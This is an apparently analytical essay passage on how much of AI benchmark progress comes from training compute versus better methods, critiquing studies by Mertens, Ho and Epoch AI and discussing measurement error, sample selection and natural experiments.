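Mertens and colleagues took parameter and token counts for 16 models, mostly large closed ones, from LifeArchitect.ai, and they acknowledge that these figures are very uncertain. Alan D. Thompson, who writes the site, lists public benchmark performance among his reasons for estimating that Grok-3 has 3 trillion parameters. That estimate later matched a figure from xAI's chief executive. But if an analyst infers a model's size from its scores and then uses the size to explain the scores, part of the relation comes from the way the size was estimated.

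The assumed 10^27.6 FLOP is 4 × 10²⁷, about 200 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI has more evidence about the hardware behind GPT-4.5 than about its total operations. It estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days (10th and 90th percentiles). An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the usual 16-bit format. The middle of both ranges, with the chips reaching 40% of their peak, gives

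63,000 chips × 10¹⁵ × 122 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.4 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is 10^26.4, a fifteenth of the paper's figure of 4 × 10²⁷. Even 100,000 chips running at full peak speed for 165 days would reach only 1.4 × 10²⁷. Using 8-bit arithmetic would double that to 2.8 × 10²⁷, which is still short of the paper's figure.

Other evidence points to the lower figure. According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), the largest data centre of December 2025 could complete just over 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month. It would have needed about ten months for a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the figure assumed for GPT-4.5, which had already come out in February 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the 10²⁷ FLOP that GPT-5 would have needed to continue the old trend as "staggering", and the figure assumed for GPT-4.5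 is four times that.

The discrepancy probably arises because the paper seems to count all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, not only the active ones. The clearest example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Using only the active parameters gives 10^24.5 FLOP, but the paper's figure is 10^25.8, which matches a calculation using all the parameters.

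GPT-4.5 may have the same problem. Fortune (2025) reported that outside experts guessed it had 4 or 5 trillion parameters, and *GPT-4.5*, by the blogger lennxa, repeats a guess of about 600 billion active parameters. With 5 trillion parameters, the paper's compute figure implies about 133 trillion training tokens. Training on that many tokens with 600 billion active parameters would take about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is within reach of the hardware Epoch describes. Such guesses are weak evidence on their own, and Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a newsletter post with similar guesses, warns of "big error bars".

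Replacing the compute figure changes the frontier sum as follows:

| Compute of GPT-4.5 | With the full-sample slope (0.789) | With the larger-model slope (0.467) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27.6, as the paper assumes | 2.9 (115% of the gain) | 1.7 (68%) |
| 10^26.4, from Epoch's hardware ranges | 2.0 (78%) | 1.2 (46%) |

With the full-sample slope and the lower compute figure, GPT-4.5 scores about 0.5 log-odds above its prediction instead of below it, as expected for a record-holder. These adjustments affect only one endpoint and aren't a new estimate. Correcting the compute of every mixture-of-experts model would also change the slopes, and could well make them steeper, because it would mostly lower the largest figures.

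### How well do the robustness checks answer this?

Mertens and colleagues anticipated the objection about outside estimates and repeated the analysis without the 16 models. DeepSeek-V3, at 73.2%, is then the best model of the last period. Compute contributes +1.5 log-odds, shared progress +0.7, the developer −0.3 and the remainder −0.7. The table has an error, because these parts add up to 1.2, its printed total is 2.5, and the two scores differ by 1.8. Compute is the largest part whichever total is right.

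Dropping the outside estimates removes one source of error, but that conclusion still depends on the compute figure for DeepSeek-V3. Counting only active parameters puts its compute at about four times that of Llama 2-70B and lowers compute's contribution from 1.5 to about 0.5, less than the 0.7 from shared progress.

Several other checks support the paper's findings. Replacing the three periods with quarters or a smooth trend in months left the variance shares almost unchanged, as did using two other versions of the log-odds curve. On MATH Level 5, compute's share of the top score was 75% in the first period and 73% in the last, while the efficiency factor rose to 11. Adding back ten reasoning models lowered the estimated contribution of compute to frontier progress, but compute remained the largest factor.

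The paper also tests whether the slope on compute changed over time. The slope was 0.642 in the first period and 0.13 to 0.16 higher in the later two, but neither increase was statistically significant. Each period includes both small and large models, so this test can't rule out the difference between them that appears in the paper's main table.

### A regression that credits methods with most of the growth

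Ho and colleagues used the method behind Epoch's capability index to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, where GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The highest score rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

One of their analyses regresses capability on both compute and release date, which is close to the direct test that Zhu's leaderboard study lacked. At fixed compute, capability rose by 0.37 units a year (interval 0.29 to 0.46). The compute needed for a given capability fell about 20-fold a year (interval 7 to 40). The frontier trend was 0.55 units a year, so about a third of the growth is left for compute to explain.

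That subtraction mixes two groups of models. The 0.37 comes from all models with a compute estimate, large and small, while the 0.55 comes only from record-holders, some of which, such as o1, have no compute estimate. A second calculation avoids this mismatch. The two published results imply that a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.28 units, so fivefold growth a year adds 0.20. Adding the 0.37 gives a total of 0.57 units a year, with 35% coming from compute.

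Ho and colleagues placed this regression in an appendix as a check. They warn that better algorithms and greater compute probably arrived together, which makes their contributions hard to separate. They trust the regression somewhat because other methods gave broadly similar answers.

The researchers tried to get around the correlation mainly by comparing models within a family, which share the same algorithms and data. They estimated the slope of capability on compute within each of three Llama families of four models and averaged the results. They then subtracted the estimated contribution of compute from every model's capability and measured how fast the remainder rose among frontier models, excluding distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs.

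The part of capability not attributed to compute rose by about 0.3 units a year, and the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year. Across the three model families, the plausible range for that yearly fall runs from none to 50-fold. The slope from Llama 3.1 is much lower than the other two, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

A third method took the slope from a line fitted to all the models, without using their release dates. The researchers expected this method to overstate the effect of compute.

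### One rate of growth, several divisions

The following table compares these estimates. The first column of numbers has been converted to tenfold steps, and the last is compute's share of the growth, calculated by assuming that frontier compute grows fivefold a year.

| Where the slope on compute comes from | Gain per tenfold compute | Yearly gain at fixed compute | Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute's share of growth |
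|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models, ignoring date | 0.51 | 0.21 | 2.7-fold | 63% |
| Llama 2 family | 0.46 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 55% |
| Average of three Llama families | 0.39 | 0.30 | 6-fold | 48% |
| Regression on compute and date | 0.28 | 0.37 | 20-fold | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 family | 0.28 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 33% |

Compute grew by 0.7 tenfolds a year, so each row's total yearly gain is 0.7 times its gain per tenfold, plus its gain at fixed compute. These totals all fall between 0.57 and 0.59 units a year, close to the observed frontier trend. The methods differ only in how much of this gain they attribute to compute, so the equal-fit problem from the invented frontier path also occurs in real data.

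The family method avoids the correlation between compute and date, but it depends on three Llama families being representative of other developers' models. If a tenfold increase in compute improves OpenAI's or Google's models more than Meta's, the Llama slope underestimates compute's contribution.

### Why catch-up estimates are so much higher

Another way to measure progress is to record the least compute that has reached a given level of capability so far. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the compute that major developers needed for a corrected MMLU-Pro score of 15% fell 50-fold, or about 8,000-fold with smaller developers included. Ho and colleagues applied this method to ten levels of capability and found reductions of 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. Another calculation, from late 2025, combined Epoch's compute estimates with Artificial Analysis's scores and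 found a median reduction of 16-fold and a weighted average of nearly 60-fold.

These are catch-up rates, and they tend to overstate the gains from better methods at the frontier, because the first model to reach a level of capability may have used far more compute than it needed. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the compute. Ho and colleagues point out that this rate, taken literally, would compound to a 5¹²-fold improvement in a year, or more than 200 million-fold.

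Small models can also learn from the outputs of large ones, and the large models' training compute isn't counted in the small models' totals. The method picks the model with the lowest estimated training compute at each level, so an underestimate for one model can become the minimum.

A 60-fold fall in the compute needed to match an old model doesn't show that better methods improved the newest model as much as 60 times more compute would have. Using such a catch-up rate to divide frontier growth between methods and compute would attribute almost none of it to compute, however much compute actually contributed.

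### An earlier split, from 2012 to 2023

Compute also received most of the credit in an earlier period. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, studied more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. Their outcome was how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection. They started from the Chinchilla scaling law and let parameters and data become more effective every year:

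effective parameters = parameters × e^(rate × years)

Effective data follows the same formula, with its own rate. In the best-supported version, the compute needed for a given level of prediction halved every 8.4 months (interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or fell about 2.7-fold each year.

If this rate held from 2014 to 2023, better methods were worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Actual compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so scale accounted for slightly under two thirds of the growth in effective compute, measured in powers of ten. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues caution that they never observed a 22,000-fold saving directly, and that some innovations may only help at large scale.

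They also calculated Shapley shares, but theirs divide up the improvement from one particular model to another, while those of Mertens and colleagues divide up the variation across a sample. They attributed 81% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3 to scaling, and 93% of the improvement between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3. Overall, compute's share ranged from 60% to 95%. They left out post-training, and they warn that developers often introduced new algorithms and larger models at the same time.

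### Where the disagreement comes from

The estimated yearly gain in efficiency depends heavily on which models are sampled. The 7.5-fold gain across all 809 models spans about 1.6 years, measured from the middle of the first period to the middle of the last, which is roughly 3.5-fold a year. For the larger models of major developers, the 51-fold gain is about 11-fold a year, within the interval of 7 to 40 from the late-2025 regression. A little over half of the models in that regression's dataset were notable by Epoch's criteria, while most of the 809 were open models and variants. Much of the apparent conflict between the efficiency estimates therefore disappears when the samples contain more similar models.

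Using the larger-model slope and Epoch's hardware figures also brings the two estimates of compute's share of the growth closer together, at 46% in the frontier sum and 48% from the Llama families. The intervals are wide, so the near match is partly luck, but it shows that the two datasets don't necessarily lead to opposite conclusions.

The estimate also depends on the choice of benchmark. The efficiency factor was higher on MATH Level 5 than on MMLU-Pro, which tests broad knowledge. The capability index also covers programming, vision and multi-step tasks, and developers may have prepared models for some of its benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers report publicly than on ones they don't. That gap could have arisen by chance, and even if it is real, it equals only about a fifth of a year's progress.

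The periods overlap but end at very different points. GPT-4.5 held the record only among models without extended reasoning. On the capability index, o1 had already passed it with a score of 2.28, and every record after October 2024 belongs to a reasoning model. GPT-5 then scored 0.56 units higher than GPT-4.5 while using less compute in its final training run, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. A frontier sum for that step would attribute a negative share of the gain to training compute. It would also leave out the compute GPT-5 uses while answering and the experiments behind it, which probably made GPT-5 more expensive to develop overall than GPT-4.5.

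The estimate of compute's share depends heavily on the method. In the late-2025 study, changing only the source of the slope raises that share from 33% to 63%. Mertens and colleagues include developer effects, which account for some of the gain that a regression on compute and date would have to attribute elsewhere. They also calculate the frontier gain by comparing two individual models instead of fitting a trend. Llama 2-70B was unusually good for its compute, so starting from it and ending at GPT-4.5 produces a large contribution from compute and a large negative remainder that offsets it.

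## What do missing and uncertain compute figures do to the comparison?

Replacing one doubtful figure, the training compute of GPT-4.5, changed compute's share of a frontier gain from 115% to 78%. Release dates are more complete and more accurate than compute figures. Epoch AI's database has a date for 3,718 of its 3,731 models but training compute for only 1,429, or 38%. When Epoch knows only the month of a release, it enters the fifteenth, so the date is wrong by about two weeks at most. Compute figures are often wrong by a factor of three, as much as frontier compute grows in eight months.

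### Which models have a figure?

Compute figures are missing mostly for leading closed models, whose developers don't release the parameters. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) checked 62 AI systems against public records up to 12 August 2026. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute figure, but only 8 of the 27 closed ones did. None of the closed systems released in 2026 had one.

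Costa chose the 62 systems for an analysis of compute and capability and calls them an audit sample, not a census. A closed 2026 model outside the sample may therefore have a compute estimate.

Missing compute figures are a bigger problem for measures that evaluators apply mainly to closed models. METR, a research organisation, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In Costa's sample, 43 systems had a compute figure and 26 had a time horizon, but only seven had both. A regression on compute and date would estimate three coefficients from those seven systems.

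Company-wide figures can't replace missing training compute figures for individual models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the computing capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and inference, but an analyst would still have to guess how much of a company's capacity went into each model.

### How uncertain are the estimates?

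Epoch records the developer's own total if there is one. Otherwise it counts operations where it can and uses the hardware method where it can't. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's ImageGPT as an example of the hardware method. OpenAI reported about 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of one V100 chip for 2,500 days. Epoch assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 30% of peak speed:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

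At 50% of peak speed, the top of the usual range, the answer would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP.

Epoch also labels each record with a 90% confidence range for its least certain figure. The table converts these ranges into months of frontier growth and into reliability, which is the share of the variation in recorded compute that comes from real differences between models. The conversion to reliability assumes bell-shaped errors and a standard deviation of one power of ten in recorded compute.

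| Epoch's label | Range, up or down | Equivalent in frontier growth | Reliability if every figure had this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3-fold | 8 months | 0.92 |
| Likely | 10-fold | 17 months | 0.63 |
| Speculative | 31-fold | 26 months | 0.18 |

Many compute estimates are more accurate than their confidence labels suggest, because each label covers a broad class and also applies to parameters and dataset size. Epoch uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate, since the figure of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP relies on second-hand reports about hardware and training time. Taken literally, the label's 31-fold margin in either direction would put GPT-4's training compute anywhere from below Llama 2-70B's to above Grok 4's.

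### How random error moves credit from compute to date

Random error in a predictor shrinks its estimated coefficient, an effect called attenuation. Adding release date to the regression makes the shrinkage worse. Suppose 80% of the variance in recorded compute is real and 20% is random error (a reliability of 0.8), and recorded compute has a correlation of 0.8 with date. Date then accounts for 64% of the variance (0.8² = 0.64), all of it real because the error is unrelated to date. The remaining 36%, which is used to estimate compute's own coefficient, consists of 16 points of real variance and 20 points of error. The estimated coefficient is therefore 16/36, or 44%, of the true one.

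In general, if q is the reliability of the compute figures and r is their correlation with date,

fraction of the coefficient that remains = (q − r²) / (1 − r²)

With a reliability of 0.9 and the same correlation, 72% remains. If the regression left out date, the fraction remaining would equal the reliability, q, so the losses would be only 10% at q = 0.9 and 20% at q = 0.8.

Date absorbs part of the missing effect, because date also predicts real compute. In the invented example of frontier progress, a tenfold increase in compute added 0.8 log-odds, better methods added 0.5 a year, and compute grew by 0.7 powers of ten a year. If the models scatter around that trend enough for a correlation of 0.8, the regression gives these results:

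| Reliability of compute | Compute coefficient | Date coefficient | Compute's apparent share of the yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 38% |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 23% |

The total gain is 1.06 log-odds a year in every row, so nothing in the overall trend would reveal the mistake.

Error in the compute figures shrinks compute's incremental R² by the same fraction as its coefficient. In the example that introduced incremental R², compute added 2.25 percentage points of R² beyond release date, and a tenfold increase in compute went with 5 more points of accuracy. If the compute figures in that example had a reliability of 0.8, then with perfect figures compute would have added about 5 points of R², and a tenfold increase would have gone with 11 more points of accuracy. Date's standardised coefficient would have fallen from 0.50 to 0.25, making compute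 the stronger predictor. A larger sample would narrow the interval around the estimate without removing the bias.

The formula assumes that scores depend linearly on date and the logarithm of compute, and that dates are exact. It also assumes that errors in log compute are unrelated to true compute, date and anything else that affects the score. q can't be smaller than r², because errors that large would have weakened the measured correlation between log compute and date. For example, if every figure were only "Likely", that correlation could not exceed about 0.79.

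### When the errors are not random

Some errors in compute figures make compute look more predictive than it is. If little is known about a model's training, Epoch can estimate its compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute to models with known figures, then finds the compute that corresponds to the new model's score. If a model scored well because of better data, this method would overestimate its compute, and the gain would appear in the regression as an effect of compute. Epoch warns analysts to exclude these estimates from any study of compute and benchmarks, and its database records the estimation method so that they can. Estimates by other people may be harder to filter out.

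Other errors grow with release date. Counting the inactive parameters of mixture-of-experts models, for instance, mostly overstates the compute of recent models. Suppose recorded log compute drifts above the truth by k powers of ten a year. If c and d are the true coefficients of compute and date, the regression finds

compute coefficient = c

date coefficient = d − c × k

If the records increasingly overstate compute over time, compute's coefficient doesn't change, but progress at fixed compute looks too slow. If they increasingly understate it, that progress looks too fast.

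Someone who knows little about a model may also estimate its compute by filling in a figure typical for its developer and year. Such a guess stays close to the trend, so it doesn't show how far the model's real compute departed from it. If the guesses are right on average, they don't bias compute's coefficient, but they make the recorded figures track release date more closely. Compute then appears to add less to what release date already predicts, and its coefficient becomes less certain.

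### What a FLOP total leaves out

Even an exact count of operations can miss much of compute's effect on a model. The forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues used only pre-training compute. Epoch's totals include later training, but they count every operation equally and leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data.

Reinforcement learning shows why counting all training compute equally is a problem. In a joint post with Google DeepMind writers, Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, OpenAI's reasoning model at its high-effort setting. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on MATH Level 5, while o1-high scored 77% and 95%. Epoch believes the additional training used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. An extra 10% is 0.04 powers of ten, so the slope of 12 points per tenfold increase predicts a gain of half a point on GPQA Diamond, compared with the actual gain of 29 points.

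Some of those 29 points come from the extra compute o1-high uses while it answers, not from training. Epoch also isn't certain that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, and its figure for the additional training is a best guess. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a clearer case because both of its scores come from a single training run. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% at the start of reinforcement learning to 71% after 8,000 steps. That training used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

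A regression on total FLOP would attribute much of these gains to release date. Whether that is a mistake depends on the question, because reinforcement learning is both a new method and a way of using compute. A single total can't show how much each use of compute contributed. Separate predictors for pre-training and later training would help, but Epoch's database has fine-tuning compute for only 260 models, or 7%.

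Counting only pre-training compute also leaves out a growing share of the total. Epoch estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, reasoning compute that started at 10% of pre-training compute would match it within five months, and a pre-training figure would then omit half of the total.

### Compute spent while answering

A model's score can rise without any change in its training compute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 with far more tokens than usual. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt added an average of 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, although the test had only twelve problems. Going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens also added about 12 points on Humanity's Last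 Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Larger budgets added only about 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench.

At the largest budget, the newer model had the higher success rate on FrontierMath in 14 of the 15 possible pairs among six models, which gives a rank correlation of 0.87 between release date and success. The correlation was the same on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, and 0.73 on Humanity's Last Exam (13 pairs). Every model had the same budget, so larger budgets for newer models can't explain these results. The analysis didn't include training compute, so it remains unclear whether newer models did better because of scale or methods.

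The compute models use to answer questions can bias the estimated effect of release date in either direction. If newer models use more tokens on a leaderboard, the estimate includes gains from this extra compute, which training FLOP doesn't measure. A tight token limit has the opposite effect. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller token budgets while the newer ones generally kept improving, so a low limit would hide part of the newer models' lead.

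### Compute inherited from a teacher

A distilled model looks very efficient if an analyst ignores the compute used to train its teacher, the larger model it learned from. According to Epoch, DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute.

Leaving out the teacher's compute for distilled models tends to flatten the slope on compute among models of the same date, because small distilled models score higher than their own training compute would explain. It also raises the date coefficient if distillation has become more common or the teachers have improved. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate and describe doing so as one of the choices open to the analyst.

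It's unclear how to add the teacher's compute to the student's, because one teacher can train many students and there is no agreed way to divide its compute among them. Synthetic data raises the same difficulty. Generating it for Microsoft's phi-4 took compute equal to about a quarter of the pre-training budget, but that figure excludes the compute used to train GPT-4o, which generated the data.

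### Which models remain in the sample?

Missing compute figures shrink the regression's sample without biasing its coefficients if disclosure depends only on compute and date, and if each has the same effect on scores in disclosed and undisclosed models. Costa thinks these conditions are unlikely to hold, because disclosure varies with time, the developer, and whether the model is open.

Recent models with known compute also score below the frontier. The models that set records on Epoch AI's capability index between February and June 2026 all came from OpenAI or Anthropic, which kept them closed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts open-weight models four months behind the closed frontier, or about 5 index points at the current rate of improvement of 14 points a year. In cybersecurity, the lag is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

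A gap of a few months matters less than the change in the sample over time. The older models include closed flagships such as GPT-4, while the newest are mostly open. This change makes progress over time look too slow if closed developers get more from the same compute, and too fast if open developers do, perhaps because their models learn from closed models' outputs. Without compute figures for the closed models, nobody can tell which. The same uncertainty applies to the 58 configurations in Zhu's test of date and compute.

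### Why restricting a sample to top models is risky

Choosing models by their compute narrows the range of compute in the sample. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points to a score, and other influences scatter scores with a standard deviation of 10 points. Compute alone explains 59% of the variation in scores if its standard deviation is one power of ten, but 26% if it is half a power of ten. The slope is still 12 points, but it is harder to estimate. Errors in the compute figures also matter more, because they stay the same size while the real differences shrink. The reliability of "Confident" figures falls from 0.92 in the wider sample to 0.66 in the narrower one.

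Choosing models by their scores distorts the slope between compute and score. Suppose scores average 40% at one level of compute and 52% at ten times as much, with a standard deviation of 10 points at each level. If an analyst keeps only models above 50%, the averages become about 55% and 59%. The gap shrinks from 12 points to less than 4 because the models with less compute pass the cutoff only if they score unusually well for their compute. If the analyst keeps only models that set a record on release, the cutoff rises over time, so the selection itself creates a link between date and score.

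Taking the best score at each level of compute introduces a different bias, in favor of levels with more models. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the expected maximum rises with the number of models, even if the typical model is no better. In the same example, the best of 100 models at the lower level would score about 65% on average, and the best of 10 at the higher level about 67%. Nearly all of compute's advantage would disappear because there were fewer models at the higher level. If there were more models at the higher level, the bias would exaggerate compute's advantage.

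## What evidence can separate the effect of compute from the effect of date?

Researchers can separate the effects of compute and date only where compute did not rise in step with date, and there are few such cases at the frontier. They have used families of models that one developer trained at several sizes, a period when the compute used for leading models grew more slowly than usual, and experiments that retrain old and new methods at several scales. Economists faced the same problem earlier, when they asked why manufactured goods get cheaper.

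### Does cost fall with time or with production?

Under Moore's law, in its general form, the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, cost falls with cumulative production, usually because manufacturers learn by producing:

Moore: cost = a × e^(−m × years)

Wright: cost = b × (cumulative production)^(−w)

If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, both laws describe the same curve, with w = m/g. Suppose cost falls 10% a year and cumulative production grows 20% a year. In a fit of Wright's law, cost will then appear to fall by a third with each doubling of production, even if production has no effect on cost.

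Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) found this pattern in real data in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, over 10 to 39 years, then fitted each law to the early part of each series and forecast the rest. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as accurate because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case.

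Nagy and colleagues also tried a model, proposed by William Nordhaus, that used both time and cumulative production as predictors. It fitted past data well, but they dropped it from the main comparison because its forecasting errors were large and inconsistent. A regression of benchmark scores on date and log compute has the same form, so a good fit to past AI models is equally weak evidence that its coefficients are right.

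Nordhaus (2009), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, argues that analysts who try to separate learning from other technological change will generally overestimate the effect of learning. The invented frontier example had the same bias, since a regression on compute alone gave a slope of 1.51 when the true effect of compute was 0.8. Nordhaus also warns that the error affects decisions, because planning models then favour technologies whose learning rates are overestimated.

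One way to separate the two effects is to find a shock that changes production for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, treat the Second World War as a natural experiment of this kind. A government at war orders aircraft because it needs them, not because they have become cheap, so production can depart from its old trend. A sudden chip shortage could provide a similar test for AI, though a less clean one if developers responded by working harder on efficiency.

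### Models of several sizes from one family

Models from the same family differ in compute but hardly at all in release date or methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used this to measure how compute affects METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 because they judged that data quality and distillation differed little between model sizes in each family.

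For Qwen 2.5, Whitfill and colleagues estimated time horizons from scores on ordinary benchmarks. They measured Llama 3.1 on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They then fitted

log(time horizon) = constant for each family and benchmark + β × log(training compute)

The constants absorb everything that models in a family share, including release date, so only differences in size within a family can determine β. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 90.6% of the remaining variation, so families with different methods seem to gain about equally from compute.

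The fit levelled off for the largest models, possibly because of how Meta trained them. Meta used the same text for every size of Llama 3.1, so the 8-billion-parameter model saw far more text per parameter than the 405-billion one. Training a small model on so much text wastes some compute. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by using scaled compute, the smallest amount of compute that could have reached the same loss.

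With 15.6 trillion tokens for every size, the Chinchilla formula gives these values for Llama 3.1:

| Parameters | Actual compute (FLOP) | Corrected compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 7.5 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 70 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 405 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |

The correction halves the smallest model's compute and barely changes the middle one's. Compute then increases 17-fold rather than ninefold between the models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, so the large gain between them looks less steep. With the correction, the shared slope accounts for 94.9% of the variation across both families.

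The corrected slope is about 0.454, so a tenfold increase in compute makes the time horizon 10^0.454, or 2.8, times as long. Whitfill and colleagues subtracted the contribution of compute from the growth in METR's time horizons and estimated that better methods were worth a 3.5-fold increase in compute each year, with a wide 95% interval of 1.9-fold to 37-fold. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it accounted for 56% of the growth, with a range of 31% to 71% across that interval.

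This is close to the 48% implied by Ho and colleagues' comparison of three Llama families, but the two estimates aren't independent, since both use Llama 3.1. Both assume that closed models gain as much from compute as these open ones do. The 30 data points also contain less information than 30 different models would. Llama 3.1 has only three sizes, so most of the points seem to be the same few Qwen models on different benchmarks.

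The returns to compute may also shrink with scale. Allowing the curve to bend raises the fit from 94.9% to 97.2%, and the curve bends downward. Scores on Epoch AI's capability index also flatten, rising 10 points from Llama 3.1-8B to Llama 3.1-70B but only 3.5 more to Llama 3.1-405B. Per tenfold increase in corrected compute, that is about 8 points for the first step and 5 for the second. However, the 90% intervals for the two larger models overlap, so the flattening could be noise.

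### When leading models fell behind the compute trend

Between 2023 and 2025, the compute used to train the best models stopped keeping pace with the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute. The largest runs kept growing about fivefold a year, but some of the resulting models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat the best competing models on benchmarks.

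The break is clearest in OpenAI's models. The table uses Epoch AI's September 2026 index scores and its compute estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-5. For GPT-4.5's compute, it uses the middle of Epoch's hardware ranges.

| Step | Training compute | Time between releases | Change in index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | about 13 times as much | 2 years | +11 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | about a quarter as much | 5 months | +12 |
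| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | about 3 times as much | 2.4 years | +24 |

If training compute had grown fivefold a year, GPT-5 would have used almost 50 times as much as GPT-4, instead of three times as much. The index rises by about 8 points per tenfold increase in compute within the Llama 3.1 family and by about 15 within Llama 2. At those rates, a threefold increase would add 4 to 8 points, so most of the 24-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came from something other than the size of the final training run. If GPT-5 used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the top of Epoch's range, compute would account for 8 to 15 of the 24 points.

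*Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, argues that larger training runs still helped. It estimates the effect of pre-training compute from eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months. Assuming that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, the post finds that GPT-4.5 performed at least as well as this trend predicts. But methods also improved in the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. If those better methods helped, the extra compute doesn't account for the whole gain.

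A change in training methods explains the step to GPT-5. Until 2024, according to Epoch AI, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for later training. New techniques for training reasoning models then made later training so productive that a developer could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, though this is a rough estimate and varies between benchmarks. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training could match one with $200 million, with $2 million of later training in each case.

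OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI lacked the time, training data and spare compute for experiments at that scale, and that competitors were pressing it to release something soon.

GPT-5 is a poor natural experiment because OpenAI cut pre-training after finding a better use for its compute. Wartime production, by contrast, rose for reasons unrelated to its cost. A regression that included GPT-5 would tend to underestimate the effect of compute, because the methods that raised its score also allowed OpenAI to train it with less compute.

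### Did progress speed up without more compute?

The capability index's growth rate changed over the same years. Epoch AI fitted one line to 13 record-setting reasoning models released since September 2024 and another to 10 record-setting models without extended reasoning. The reasoning line rises 14 points a year and the other rises 6.

The rate of 6 points a year comes from a line that runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so it also covers some months after September 2024. When GPT-4.5 came out, the line for reasoning models was already about 8 points higher. Reasoning models therefore brought both a jump in scores and a faster rise.

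An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to December 2025, fitted a single line with one bend to the records, without sorting models by type. The best fit put the bend in April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two rates is 1.3 to 3.1, so some acceleration is likely but its size is uncertain.

The estimated date of the bend is some evidence against the idea that reasoning models caused all of the change, because its interval ends in August 2024, the month before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. But Epoch AI required the two straight lines to meet, so a sudden jump in the data could have made the estimated bend too early. Epoch AI also did not test a smooth curve with no bend.

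Growth in pre-training compute cannot explain the faster pace, since the compute of the leading models was growing unusually slowly. A fixed date trend cannot explain it either. Extending the line of 8.3 points per year from April 2024 would have predicted a gain of about 11 points by August 2025, but the fitted line rose by about 20. The date coefficient is only the average effect of the methods developers found in a given period.

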